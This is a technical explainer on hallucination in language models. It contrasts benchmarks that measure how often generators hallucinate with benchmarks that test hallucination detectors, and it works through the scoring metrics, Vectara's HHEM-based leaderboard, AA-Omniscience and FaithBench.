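# Benchmarks that test hallucination detectors, and how they differ from benchmarks that measure hallucination rates

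## Detectors, generators and the scores used to test them

A language model hallucinates when it generates text that reads well but is false or unsupported by the material it was given. Researchers study hallucination with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a fixed scoring method. Some benchmarks measure how often a model hallucinates, and others test how well a detector identifies hallucinations. Both kinds use the same vocabulary and sometimes the same data, so their scores are easy to confuse.

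*TRUE* (2022), by Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues, includes a news sentence reporting that Phyllis Schlafly, a prominent American conservative, died at the age of 92. A summary of that sentence says she died at 87 but is otherwise correct. Evaluating the model that wrote the summary means measuring how often it makes mistakes like this one, while evaluating a detector, a program built to catch such mistakes, means checking whether it flags this summary and leaves accurate summaries unflagged.

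The generator is the model that writes the text. A detector is anything that judges whether the text is hallucinated, such as a small classifier, a second language model or a pipeline that includes a search engine.

A rate benchmark tests a generator. It uses the same documents or questions, instructions and judging method for every generator. The generator writes new text, and the result is the share of that text that is hallucinated. A meta-evaluation benchmark tests a detector. It provides a fixed set of outputs, each labeled as hallucinated or sound, usually by a human reader, and the result is how well the detector recovers those labels. Some of these sets contain natural hallucinations, which a generator produced while doing an ordinary task. Others contain constructed ones, which someone inserted by hand or by rule, or told a model to write. The label may apply to a whole response,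 a sentence, a single claim or a span of text, and this unit is called the benchmark's granularity.

*Unified Hallucination Detection for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction when it sorts earlier benchmarks by purpose. It lists POPE and AMBER, which test models that describe images, as measuring how much generators hallucinate, and HaluEval, a collection of errors written by ChatGPT, as testing detectors.

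People can count the hallucinations for a rate benchmark. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had three annotators read each of 2,500 one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. Few can repeat such slow work for every new model, so a detector usually does the counting. The accuracy of the published rate then depends on the accuracy of the detector, which has to be measured with a meta-evaluation benchmark.

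### Faithful and factual

The annotators in that study found hallucinations in 73.1% to 79.3% of the summaries from each of four models. They also read the summaries that BBC journalists had written for the same articles, without being told to treat them differently, and marked 76.9% of them as containing hallucinations.

Maynez and colleagues count a summary as hallucinated if it contains any span that the input document does not support. The journalists' summaries can meet this definition without being made up, because each one is the opening line of a BBC article and often contains a fact that the rest of the article never repeats. One article in the study is about the choice of a candidate for mayor of London. The journalist's summary and one model's summary both mention the year, 2016, which is correct but does not appear in the document.

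A statement is faithful if the source the generator worked from supports it, and factual if it is true of the world, whatever the source says. "2016" is factual but unfaithful. *A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation* (Qi, Gui and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of the reverse, in which a source text misnames Taylor Swift's album *1989* as *1988*. A summary that repeats "1988" is faithful but false, and correcting the title would make it true but unfaithful.

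True but unsupported statements are a minority of model errors, at least in the 2020 data. For the best of the four models, 7.8% of all summaries were unfaithful but factual, and more than 90% of its hallucinations were wrong by both standards. The choice of standard still determines what a detector has to do. Honovich and colleagues use strict faithfulness because they consider support from a given text better defined than truth in general. A detector that looks facts up on the web will accept "2016", which counts as an error on their kind of benchmark but as a correct answer on a factuality benchmark. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, formally define a detector's score as a function of both the detector and the benchmark.

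### How detectors work

Qi and colleagues surveyed 105 automatic evaluation methods and have since extended the survey to cover work up to July 2025. Most of the methods belong to a few families.

An entailment model is a classifier that takes two texts and estimates whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. When it is used as a detector, the first text is the source and the second is the output. Its estimate depends heavily on how much text it compares at once. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a three-sentence summary whose last sentence has no basis in the document. When an entailment model compared the whole document with the whole summary, it put the probability of entailment at 0.91. When it compared one pair of sentences at a time, it scored the first two summary sentences at 0.98 and 0.99 and the third at 0.04.

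Claim-by-claim checking breaks a response into small factual statements and checks each against the source or retrieved evidence. Its score therefore depends on how the response is split as well as how the statements are checked. A related method generates questions from the summary, answers them from both the summary and the source, and compares the answers. For example, the answer to "How old was Schlafly?" is 87 in one text and 92 in the other.

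An LLM judge is a language model prompted to decide whether an output is hallucinated, with or without the source in front of it.

Some detectors check whether repeated samples agree, which requires no source. They ask the generator the same question several times and treat disagreement among the answers as a sign of possible hallucination, on the theory that invented details vary from one attempt to the next. This fails when the generator gives the same wrong answer every time. It also requires between 5 and 20 generations per query, according to *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026).

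A probe is a small classifier that uses the generator's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it writes, to predict whether the output is hallucinated. Similar methods that need less computation use only the probabilities the generator assigned to its own words.

These families differ in how much access to the generator they need. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 16 detectors into black-box methods, which use only text, gray-box methods, which also use word probabilities, and white-box methods, which use the generator's activations. These requirements limit which detectors a meta-evaluation benchmark can test. If the benchmark consists of stored text from a closed commercial model, an entailment model or an LLM judge can run on it, but a probe on that model's activations cannot. *OpenHalDet* uses responses from open-weight models so that all 16 detectors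 can run on the same outputs. Li and colleagues found that deeper access raises the best achievable score but does not reliably produce good results.

### Four outcomes, six scores

Suppose a test set has 100 summaries, of which 20 are hallucinated. That share, 20%, is the prevalence. A detector that gives a yes or no on each summary can produce four outcomes:

| | Labelled hallucinated | Labelled sound | Total |
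|---|---|---|---|
| Detector flags it | 16 hits | 8 false alarms | 24 |
| Detector passes it | 4 misses | 72 correct passes | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The usual scores all come from these cells:

- Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of hallucinated items that the detector flags: 16/20 = 80%.
- Specificity is the share of sound items that it leaves unflagged: 72/80 = 90%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that really are hallucinated: 16/24 = 67%.
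- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity): 73%.
- Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right: (16 + 72)/100 = 88%.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity: (80% + 90%)/2 = 85%.

Accuracy is the easiest score to understand but also the easiest to inflate. A detector that passes every summary scores 80% on this set, because 80 of the summaries are sound. Its sensitivity is zero and its specificity is 100%, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing. Laban and colleagues chose balanced accuracy for this reason. In the six datasets they pooled, the share of sound summaries ranges from under 7% to over 90%, so the same plain accuracy would have meant something different on each.

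These scores are only meaningful if the test set includes both columns of the table, hallucinated items and sound ones. A detector that always answers yes would get a perfect score on a set of only hallucinated items, as would one that always answers no on a set of only sound items. *BenHalluEval* (2026), a Bengali benchmark, tests the two kinds of item on separate tracks and averages the two error rates. The result equals one minus balanced accuracy, so lower is better, and the detector in the table would get 15%.

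F1 depends on which class is the target, because it leaves out correct verdicts on the other class. The detector above has an F1 of 73% when hallucinated items are the target and 92% when sound items are, based on the same 100 verdicts. Its balanced accuracy is 85% either way. To interpret an F1 score, readers need to know the target class and how common hallucinations are, since precision in flagging hallucinations falls as they get rarer.

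Most detectors do not start from a yes or no. They give each item a number, and someone picks a threshold above which the number counts as a flag. A lower threshold catches more errors and raises more false alarms. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, scores a detector without fixing the threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves, and the area under it equals the probability that a random hallucinated item gets a higher number than a random sound one. Say two hallucinated summaries get 0.9 and 0.4, and three sound ones get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. That makes six pairs. The 0.9 beats all three sound summaries and the 0.4 beats two of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A value of 0.5 is chance. (Some papers multiply by 100.)

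AUROC measures how well a detector ranks items, but not where to set the threshold. Laban and colleagues set the threshold separately for each dataset, using labelled examples from that dataset. Someone who applies the detector to a new kind of text has no such examples to tune on and may get worse results than the published figure.

The remaining score, Cohen's kappa, measures how far two labellers agree beyond what chance would produce. Suppose two people each mark 10 of 100 summaries as hallucinated, with 5 in common. They agree on 90 summaries, the 5 that both mark and the 85 that neither does. Two people marking 10% at random would agree 82% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance: (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to larger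 groups. Laban and colleagues report values from 0.53 to 0.80 for the four of their datasets that had more than one labeller per summary, so the labels used to test detectors are themselves uncertain, more in some datasets than in others.

### From ranking systems to judging examples

Before these scores became standard, researchers evaluated generated text automatically with metrics from machine translation. The best known, BLEU, counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a human one. *Human vs Automatic Metrics* (2018) recounts that developers designed these metrics to rate whole systems. Researchers therefore averaged the metric over each system's output, did the same with human ratings, and checked whether the two averages correlated across systems. BLEU did well on this test. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation evaluation*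 (2019) reports that, for translation into English, BLEU's correlation with human judgment was above 0.9 across systems but below 0.5 on individual segments of text.

The gap arises because false alarms and missed hallucinations cancel out in an average. The detector in the table flags 24 summaries where 20 are hallucinated, overstating the rate by four percentage points. With four false alarms instead of eight, it would report exactly 20% and still be wrong about eight summaries. If its errors offset each other in the same way for every generator, it would rank the generators perfectly, and the ranking would not show that it misses one hallucination in five.

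A metric that correlates highly with human judgment across systems may still fail to separate the systems people care about. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, looked only at pairs of summarizers with similar automatic scores, which are common in practice. On these pairs, their best estimate of the correlation between human judgment and ROUGE, the standard word-overlap metric for summaries, was near zero.

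Laban and colleagues had already treated inconsistency detection in summaries as a yes-or-no decision on each summary. Honovich and colleagues extended this to other tasks. They took 11 existing datasets covering summaries, dialogue, fact verification and paraphrase, each with its own labelling scheme, and converted all the labels to a yes-or-no judgement of whether the whole text is consistent with its source. For instance, where experts had rated summaries from 1 to 5, a summary counted as consistent only if every expert gave it a 5. The team then ran 12 metrics on the relabelled datasets and reported AUROC for each dataset.

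This made it possible to mark each of a detector's verdicts as right or wrong. Researchers can now count misses and false alarms and decide whether a detector is good enough to filter a model's output, where individual errors don't cancel out. They no longer need to compare many generators to test a detector. They can also run detectors from different areas of the field on the same test, which matters because the people who build detectors often build the tests too. Qi and colleagues found that 46.7% of the evaluation methods they surveyed came with their own dataset or benchmark.

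Two entailment-based detectors averaged 81.5 and 81.4 on the 100-point scale, and a question-based one averaged 80.7. The next best method scored 72.2, and simple word overlap scored 63.8. Averaging the three leaders' scores on each example gave 86.0, which suggests that they made different mistakes. Because each example had its own score, Honovich and colleagues could also compare results by source length. All three leaders did worse when the source was longer than 200 tokens (roughly, words).

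They could also read the failures. Of 80 examples that all three leading detectors got wrong, 35 had the wrong label, compared with 10 in a random sample of 100. Even a perfect detector would have been scored as wrong on the mislabeled examples, and as detectors improve, such examples will make up a larger share of their apparent errors.

However, a detector that judges single examples well may still compare whole systems wrongly. *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics* (2024) shows that a translation metric can track human judgment well on individual segments and still misrank systems, because it scores some systems' output more leniently than others'. The same could happen with hallucination detectors. Suppose two generators each hallucinate in 20 summaries out of 100, and a detector catches 18 of the first generator's hallucinations and 10 of the second's, with 5 false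 alarms for each. It will report hallucination rates of 23% and 15%, although the true rate is 20% for both.

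## Vectara's leaderboard: a hallucination rate measured by a detector

Since 2023, Vectara, which sells AI search and question-answering systems to businesses, has published a leaderboard that ranks language models by how often they hallucinate when they summarize a document. Vectara relies entirely on a detector to count the hallucinations.

### From document to published rate

Vectara sends each article in a private collection to the generator with the same prompt. Vectara instructs the generator to write a concise summary that uses only the information in the passage and is no longer than a fifth of the original. If the generator cannot summarize the text, it is instructed to return a set sentence saying so.

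The detector is the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), a classifier trained only for this task and named after Simon Mark Hughes, who led its development. HHEM reads the article and the summary and gives the summary a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the article fully supports it. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination, and the published rate is the percentage of summaries that do.

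*HHEM 2.1*, Vectara's announcement of an earlier version of the detector, gives an example. The source is a short passage that describes the plot of the film *Boyhood* and names three of the actors. The summary adds that Richard Linklater directed the film and wrote it with Vanessa Taylor, neither of which is in the passage. HHEM-2.1 scores the summary at 0.2576, so it counts as a hallucination. Linklater did direct *Boyhood*, but the leaderboard measures faithfulness to the source, so additions count as hallucinations even when they are true.

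A summary with one unsupported detail counts the same as a summary with ten. Longer summaries have more chances to include an unsupported detail, and summary length varies a lot between generators. In August 2025 the average summary was 65 words for Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash and 139 for DeepSeek-R1-0528, according to a copy of the leaderboard's page in Ecosyste.ms' *hallucination-leaderboard*. A generator can also do well by copying sentences from the article, since copied text is always supported.

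Vectara leaves refusals out of the hallucination rate and reports a separate answer rate, the share of articles that the generator summarized. A generator that skips hard articles can therefore have a lower hallucination rate than it would if it summarized all of them. For example, a generator that summarizes 95% of the articles and has a published rate of 5% hallucinates on 4.75% of the full collection. If it would also have hallucinated on every article it skipped, its rate for the full collection would be 9.75%.

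### New documents and new detectors

Vectara has changed both the articles and the detector since the leaderboard's first version. HHEM-1.0 could process only 512 tokens, too few for a long article. In 2024, Vectara replaced it on the leaderboard with HHEM-2.1, which the company says handles up to 4,096 tokens and is more accurate. Changing the detector can change a rate even when the generator's text stays the same. The open version of HHEM-1.0 gave the *Boyhood* summary a score of 0.9788, so the summary would have counted as sound.

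By 2025, many of the best models on the leaderboard had nearly the same score. More than 40 of the models listed that August had rates between 1% and 3%. Vectara calculated these rates from the 831 short articles, out of an original 1,000, that every model had summarized. A rate of 2% is about 17 flagged summaries. Sampling error alone is about one percentage point in either direction, so much of the ranking among these models could have been due to chance.

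Vectara then relaunched the leaderboard with a larger and harder collection of articles, shortly after Google released Gemini 3 Pro. About half of the new articles are what Vectara calls high-complexity text, such as a technical manual explaining how a chip selects its boot mode, and the rest are simpler. The subjects include law, medicine and finance. The leaderboard's detector is HHEM-2.3, a commercial model, according to both Vectara's *Hallucination Detection* and DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard*, which describes the project as of May 2026.

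| | August 2025 | Relaunched leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 831 used, out of 1,000 | more than 7,700 |
| Length | short, mostly news | up to 32,000 tokens |
| Detector | HHEM-2.1 | HHEM-2.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | above 10% |
| Grok-4 | 4.8% | above 10% |

Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest hallucination rate at the relaunch among models that answered at least 95% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were also above 10%. These scores are from the relaunch, and the models' developers have since released newer ones.

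OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was slightly ahead of Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite on the old leaderboard and far behind it on the new one. It may summarize long technical text poorly. But the prompt and the detector changed along with the articles, and HHEM-2.3 may be catching errors in its summaries that HHEM-2.1 missed. Scoring the same summaries with both detectors would distinguish between these explanations.

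### The measured rate

The effect of the detector's errors on the published rate follows from its sensitivity and specificity. Suppose a generator hallucinates in a share p of its summaries. The measured rate q is the sum of the hallucinated summaries that the detector catches and the sound ones that it flags by mistake, each as a share of the total:

q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

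Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95. If one generator hallucinates in 5% of its summaries, the detector correctly flags 3.5% of all its summaries and wrongly flags another 4.75%, so the measured rate is 8.25%. If a second generator hallucinates in 10% of its summaries, the two parts are 7% and 4.5%, so the measured rate is 11.5%. The second generator hallucinates twice as often as the first, but its measured rate is only about 1.4 times as high.

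Rearranging the formula shows why:

q = (1 − specificity) + p × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Because of the first term, a generator that never hallucinated would still get a measured rate of 5% with this detector. The expression in the second bracket is a multiplier, here 0.65, so each extra percentage point of real hallucination adds only 0.65 of a point to the measured rate.

The multiplier also equals twice the detector's balanced accuracy minus one. If a detector performs equally well on a meta-evaluation benchmark and a leaderboard, we can use its balanced accuracy on the benchmark to calculate how much the leaderboard would shrink the differences between generators. At a balanced accuracy of 50%, the multiplier is zero and every generator would get the same rate.

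*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025), written partly by Vectara researchers, tested HHEM-2.1-Open, the public version of the older detector. Its balanced accuracy was 76.6% on AggreFact, a set of summaries from models that predate ChatGPT, and 64.4% on RAGTruth summaries, which come from newer models. It was 52.6% on FaithBench, whose builders chose articles that detectors disagreed about. At 64.4%, the multiplier is about 0.29, so a true gap of ten points between two generators would show up as a gap of about three.

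HHEM-2.3 does much better than HHEM-2.1-Open in Vectara's own tests. On the RAGTruth summaries, its sensitivity was at least 0.758 for every range of document lengths, while HHEM-2.1-Open's was never above 0.377. Switching between detectors with sensitivities this different could double a generator's measured hallucination rate even if its summaries stayed the same.

The newer detector's performance also varies with document length. Vectara tested it on meeting summaries from another labelled set, TofuEval, and reported sensitivity and balanced accuracy, which together determine specificity. Sensitivity was 0.586 and specificity about 0.97 for shorter source texts, compared with 0.732 and about 0.99 for longer ones. If a generator hallucinated in exactly 20% of its summaries at every length, this detector would measure a rate of 13.9% on the shorter texts and 15.6% on the longer ones. Vectara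 reports that hallucination rates on its leaderboard rise with article length, which is plausible, but the detector could account for part of such a rise. A detector might also understate a rise, since HHEM-2.1-Open became less sensitive with length on TofuEval's media interviews.

Whether a detector overstates or understates the hallucination rate depends on the true rate as well. Tamber and colleagues also built FaithJudge, an LLM judge whose prompt includes other summaries of the same article with the errors marked by people. On 599 human-labelled summaries, it had a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 87%. People had labelled 66% of these summaries as hallucinated and FaithJudge flagged 58%, so it understated the rate. With the same sensitivity and specificity, it would flag about 20% of summaries from a generator that hallucinates 10% of the time. When hallucinations are rare, most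 summaries are sound, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than misses.

### Recovering the true rate

The formula can be solved for p:

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For a measured rate of 11.5% and the detector in the first example, this gives (0.115 − 0.05)/0.65, or 10%, which matches the true rate in that example. The calculation requires the detector's sensitivity and specificity on this generator's summaries of these documents, at the threshold the leaderboard uses, and figures from another dataset are only a guess at those values.

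Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite's published 3.3% shows how much depends on that guess:

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Implied true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.99 | 3.3% |
| 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.4% |
| 0.40 | 0.99 | 5.9% |
| 0.70 | 0.95 | below zero |

The last row is impossible because a detector with a specificity of 0.95 would have flagged about 5% of the summaries even if all of them were sound, which is more than it actually flagged. Its specificity on this model's summaries must be higher than 0.95.

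By the same reasoning, a detector's error rates do not carry over well between datasets. The lowest rate on the August 2025 leaderboard was 0.6%, so HHEM-2.1 can have flagged at most about 0.6% of that model's sound summaries. On TofuEval, Vectara's figures for the open version imply false-alarm rates of 8% to 10%. The two versions of HHEM-2.1 differ, but the difference in texts probably explains more of the gap. Correcting the leaderboard with the TofuEval figures would give negative hallucination rates for most of the leading models.

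A safer method is to have people check a random sample of the summaries that the detector flagged and another of those it passed. Say the measured rate is 3.3%, and the people checking find that 80% of the flagged summaries and 2% of the passed ones are hallucinated. The true rate is then 0.033 × 0.80 + 0.967 × 0.02, or about 4.6%. The second sample takes most of the work because hallucinations are rare among the passed summaries. People have to check hundreds of them to estimate that 2% with any precision, and repeat this for each generator.

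### When a ranking reverses

People who use a leaderboard to choose a model may not care about the true rates as long as the ranking is right. If the detector does better than chance and has the same sensitivity and specificity for every generator, the ranking is right apart from sampling error, because every generator's measured rate then equals the same floor plus the same multiple of its true rate.

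The ranking can be wrong when the detector's sensitivity differs between generators. Suppose its specificity is 0.95 for both generators. Generator A hallucinates in 10% of its summaries, and its errors are obvious, such as wrong names and dates, so the detector catches 90% of them. Its measured rate is 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 13.5%. Generator B hallucinates in 12%, but its errors are subtle shifts of meaning, and the detector catches only 40%. Its measured rate is 0.12 × 0.40 + 0.88 × 0.05 = 9.2%, so B ranks better than A even though it hallucinates more often.

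The difference in sensitivity doesn't have to be this large for B to rank above A. With A's numbers unchanged, B would rank higher whenever the detector caught less than about 76% of B's errors. HalDec-Bench, which breaks down detector results by generator, contains evidence that stronger generators make errors that are harder to catch. If that holds for summaries, a leaderboard of this kind is biased in favor of the strongest models.

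Tamber and colleagues ranked ten models by the number of summaries that human annotators had marked as hallucinated, then compared this ranking with the one on Vectara's old leaderboard. The leaderboard put 16 of the 45 pairs of models in the opposite order, while a random ranking would be expected to reverse 22 or 23. FaithJudge reversed six. The comparison puts HHEM at a disadvantage, because the leaderboard used its full set of articles while the annotators read summaries of only 75, picked because they were difficult for detectors. Some of the 16 reversals must come from this difference in articles. FaithJudge scored the same summaries that the annotators had labelled, and it also had labelled examples to work from.

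The two approaches also give very different rates. *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists GPT-4o at 15.85% and DeepSeek-R1-0528 at 9.78%. Vectara's August 2025 leaderboard had GPT-4o at 1.5% and R1-0528 at 7.7%, so the order of the two models is reversed here too. FaithJudge's test material is harder by design. It includes question answering and descriptions of businesses as well as summaries. For the part taken from RAGTruth, the team dropped every source on which none of the original models had hallucinated. Each rate applies to one set of documents and one detector, so neither 1.5% nor 15.85% is GPT-4o's general hallucination rate.

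### Answer keys and open-ended judges

Some rate benchmarks make the detector's job easier by using questions with short, known answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 such questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The generator answers from memory, without documents or web search, and is told to answer only if it is confident. A language model then compares the answer with a reference answer and grades it as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8, so "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If the generator replies that it is not certain, the question counts as not attempted.

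The grader is a language model and can still be wrong, but it only has to decide whether two short answers match. It doesn't have to find an error in a page of text or know anything about coke. Jackson and colleagues tried several models as the grader and chose the one that agreed best with grading by hand. A wrong reference answer would still penalize generators that get the question right.

AA-Omniscience defines its hallucination rate differently from Vectara. It divides the incorrect answers by all the questions that the generator did not get right:

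hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

This rate measures what a generator does when it doesn't know the answer. A generator that answers 90% of questions correctly, gets 9% wrong and declines 1% has a hallucination rate of 90%. In the original test, Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 16% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 26%, so it was wrong on about 22% of all questions. The first generator makes fewer than half as many errors, but its hallucination rate is more than three times as high. A second score, originally called the Omniscience Index, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. A model that declined every question would score zero, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the first test.

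Claude 4.1 Opus had the best index in that test, 4.8. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, drops questions that had become too easy. Its methodology lists 3,000 questions. Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first on the new version with an index of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Carbon's two scores imply that it answers about 59% of the questions correctly and about 5% incorrectly.

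Even with an answer key, the published scores depend on the grader. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the model that graded AA-Omniscience with GPT-5.6 Luna and updated its published results. It changed the graders of two other benchmarks at the same time, and most models' scores on the company's overall index changed by less than a point. Vectara's relaunch caused a much larger change, but the Artificial Analysis index combines several benchmarks, which would dilute a larger change in any one of them.

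Short questions cover only a small part of what people ask language models to do. A question that calls for a long answer can be answered correctly in too many ways for an answer key to list. HalluLens (2025) has three parts, which cover both short and long answers. The first compares the generator's answers to short questions about facts in Wikipedia with reference answers. In the second, a judging pipeline splits long answers into claims and checks them against Wikipedia. The third uses questions about things that do not exist, such as invented animals and medicines, and the judge only has to decide whether the generator treated them as real.

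HalluHard (2026), a more open-ended benchmark, asks a generator questions about law, medicine, research and programming over several turns and requires citations for factual statements. The judge has to search the web, open the cited sources and decide whether they support what the generator wrote. It can fail at any of these steps, for instance by not finding a document that exists. Other leaderboards give the judge the source, as Vectara does, but use general-purpose language models as judges. Google's FACTS Grounding combined the verdicts of three judges from different companies, in case a judge scored its own output too highly.

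An open-ended judge has to be tested like any other detector, and the results so far are mixed. Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, compared six sets of hallucination metrics on four datasets, with outputs from 37 language models. The metrics often disagreed with human judgments and did not improve consistently as the generators got larger. Using GPT-4 as the judge gave the best results overall. In tests on summaries by Tamber and colleagues, the best general-purpose judge, GPT-4o, also did better than HHEM-2.1-Open, a far smaller model. GPT-4o's average balanced accuracy on the four labelled sets was 77.4%, against 65.8% for HHEM-2.1-Open.

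### The case for automatic rates

If 100 generators each summarized 7,700 articles, they would produce 770,000 summaries, about 300 times as many as the annotators read for Maynez and colleagues. Vectara found that HHEM-2.1 took 0.6 seconds to check a 4,096-token text on a consumer graphics card. At that speed, it could check one generator's 7,700 summaries in under an hour and a half. A claim-by-claim method using GPT-4 took up to 35 seconds per text, so the same job could take about three days.

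A fixed classifier also gives the same summary the same score from year to year, whereas a judge that runs on a commercial model can change when the company updates the model. Vectara ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges on RAGTruth and found precision and recall nearly the reverse of those in the RAGTruth paper, although both had used the same prompt template. Vectara suspects that OpenAI's updates caused the difference. It sells a competing detector and did not test this explanation, but a change in the judge could distort any comparison of this year's rates with last year's. Vectara also has a stake in the ranking, since one of its own models was fifth on the August 2025 leaderboard.

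Repeatability doesn't remove bias, but a constant bias matters little when models' rates differ widely. On that leaderboard, Falcon-7B, a small model from 2023, had a rate of 29.9%, and Gemini-2.0-Flash had 0.7%. If the detector's false-alarm rate was the same for both, Gemini could have been the worse of the two only if the detector missed at least 97% of its errors while catching nearly all of Falcon's. The two models' errors are unlikely to differ that much in style. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much closer, at 1.5% and 2.0%. Even without false alarms or sampling error, their true rates would be equal if the detector caught GPT-4o's errors three-quarters as often as GPT-4.1's.

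## FaithBench: one set of human labels for generators and detectors

FaithBench is a set of 750 summaries in which people have marked the hallucinations. Each summary's generator is known, so *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the same labels to report both hallucination rates for generators and scores for detectors.

### Choosing the summaries

The summaries come from Vectara's leaderboard and cover its original collection of short articles, which Vectara has since replaced. Bao's team, most of whom worked at Vectara, kept the output of ten models from eight families: GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-Turbo, two sizes of Llama 3.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and small models from the Mistral, Phi, Qwen and Command-R families. All ten were in use in 2024, and most were cheaper models. Much stronger models have come out since.

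Some of the passages are designed to mislead. One mentions a song called "Hourglass" by the duo Disclosure and then an album called *Hourglass* by James Taylor. GPT-4o's summary puts the song on Taylor's album, a claim the passage doesn't support.

To decide which passages to label, the team ran five detectors on the summaries: Google's True-NLI and TrueTeacher classifiers, HHEM-2.1-Open, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo as LLM judges. A summary counted as challenging if the detectors disagreed about it. The team ranked the passages by how many of their ten summaries were challenging and took the top 115, each of which had at least seven. Selecting whole passages meant that every generator was evaluated on the same texts. The team then dropped passages full of sports jargon or stray image captions, which left 75.

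Bao and colleagues selected hard cases because expert time is scarce and detectors already catch the obvious errors. This is a good reason to skip errors that all five detectors flagged. But errors that all five missed produce no disagreement either, so the selection tends to leave those out too, even though they are where detectors most need improvement.

### Questionable, benign and unwanted

Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, labelled the summaries. Two or three people read each one, marked every suspicious span and gave it one of three labels:

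| Label | Passage | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Questionable | The train was 2 hours 45 minutes late | The train was almost 3 hours late |
| Benign | President Biden visited Japan today | Joe Biden was in Japan today |
| Unwanted | People believed the Earth was flat | The Earth was flat |

An unwanted hallucination contradicts the passage or adds something that is neither supported nor true. A benign one goes beyond the passage, but common knowledge or a reasonable inference supports it, so most readers would accept it. The correct but unsupported "2016" in the BBC summaries would probably count as benign. A span is questionable if people could reasonably disagree about whether it is a hallucination.

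With only a yes-or-no label, annotators would have to treat "Joe" like an invented fact, although readers often welcome additions of this kind. They would also have to call "almost 3 hours" either a hallucination or consistent, which would hide their doubt. That doubt shows in how often they agreed, which the team measured with Krippendorff's alpha. Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It was 0.749 for telling unwanted hallucinations from consistent summaries, those with nothing marked. It fell to 0.582 when questionable was a separate class and benign summaries counted as consistent. Both figures are from after the annotators had discussed their differences. Before that, alpha could be as low as zero.

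To score detectors, the team still needed a yes or no for each summary. They ranked the labels from best to worst as consistent, benign, questionable and unwanted, and gave each summary the worst label that any annotator had given any of its spans. They then counted unwanted and questionable summaries as hallucinated, and benign and consistent ones as not hallucinated. A summary can therefore count as hallucinated because one annotator doubted one phrase. The published rates imply 424 unwanted summaries, 77 questionable, 74 benign and 175 consistent, so 67% count as hallucinated.

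### Rates and scores from the same labels

The hallucination rate of each generator depends on which labels count. These are six of the ten:

| Generator | Unwanted only | Unwanted or questionable | All three labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40% | 53% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44% | 53% | 61% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 48% | 55% | 68% |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 48% | 61% | 83% |
| Mistral-7B | 69% | 77% | 84% |
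| Command-R | 68% | 84% | 92% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet ties for third place if only unwanted hallucinations count, but ranks seventh if all three labels count, because 21% of its summaries had benign as their worst label. Each model has only 75 summaries, so small differences between models mean little. For example, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B differ by one summary in the middle column.

Bao's team found that their rankings generally matched the ranking on Vectara's leaderboard. When all three labels are counted, only 5 of the 45 pairs of models are in the opposite order. Tamber's team later counted 16 reversed pairs for the same ten models. The leaderboard may have changed between the two papers, or the teams may have combined the annotators' labels differently.

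The detectors did poorly. RAGAS, a claim-by-claim method, had the best balanced accuracy (62.3%) and the best macro F1 (57.1%), both when running on GPT-4o. (Macro F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for identifying hallucinated items and one for identifying sound items.) OpenAI's o1-mini reached 61.2% balanced accuracy as a judge, and HHEM-2.1-Open reached 52.0%.

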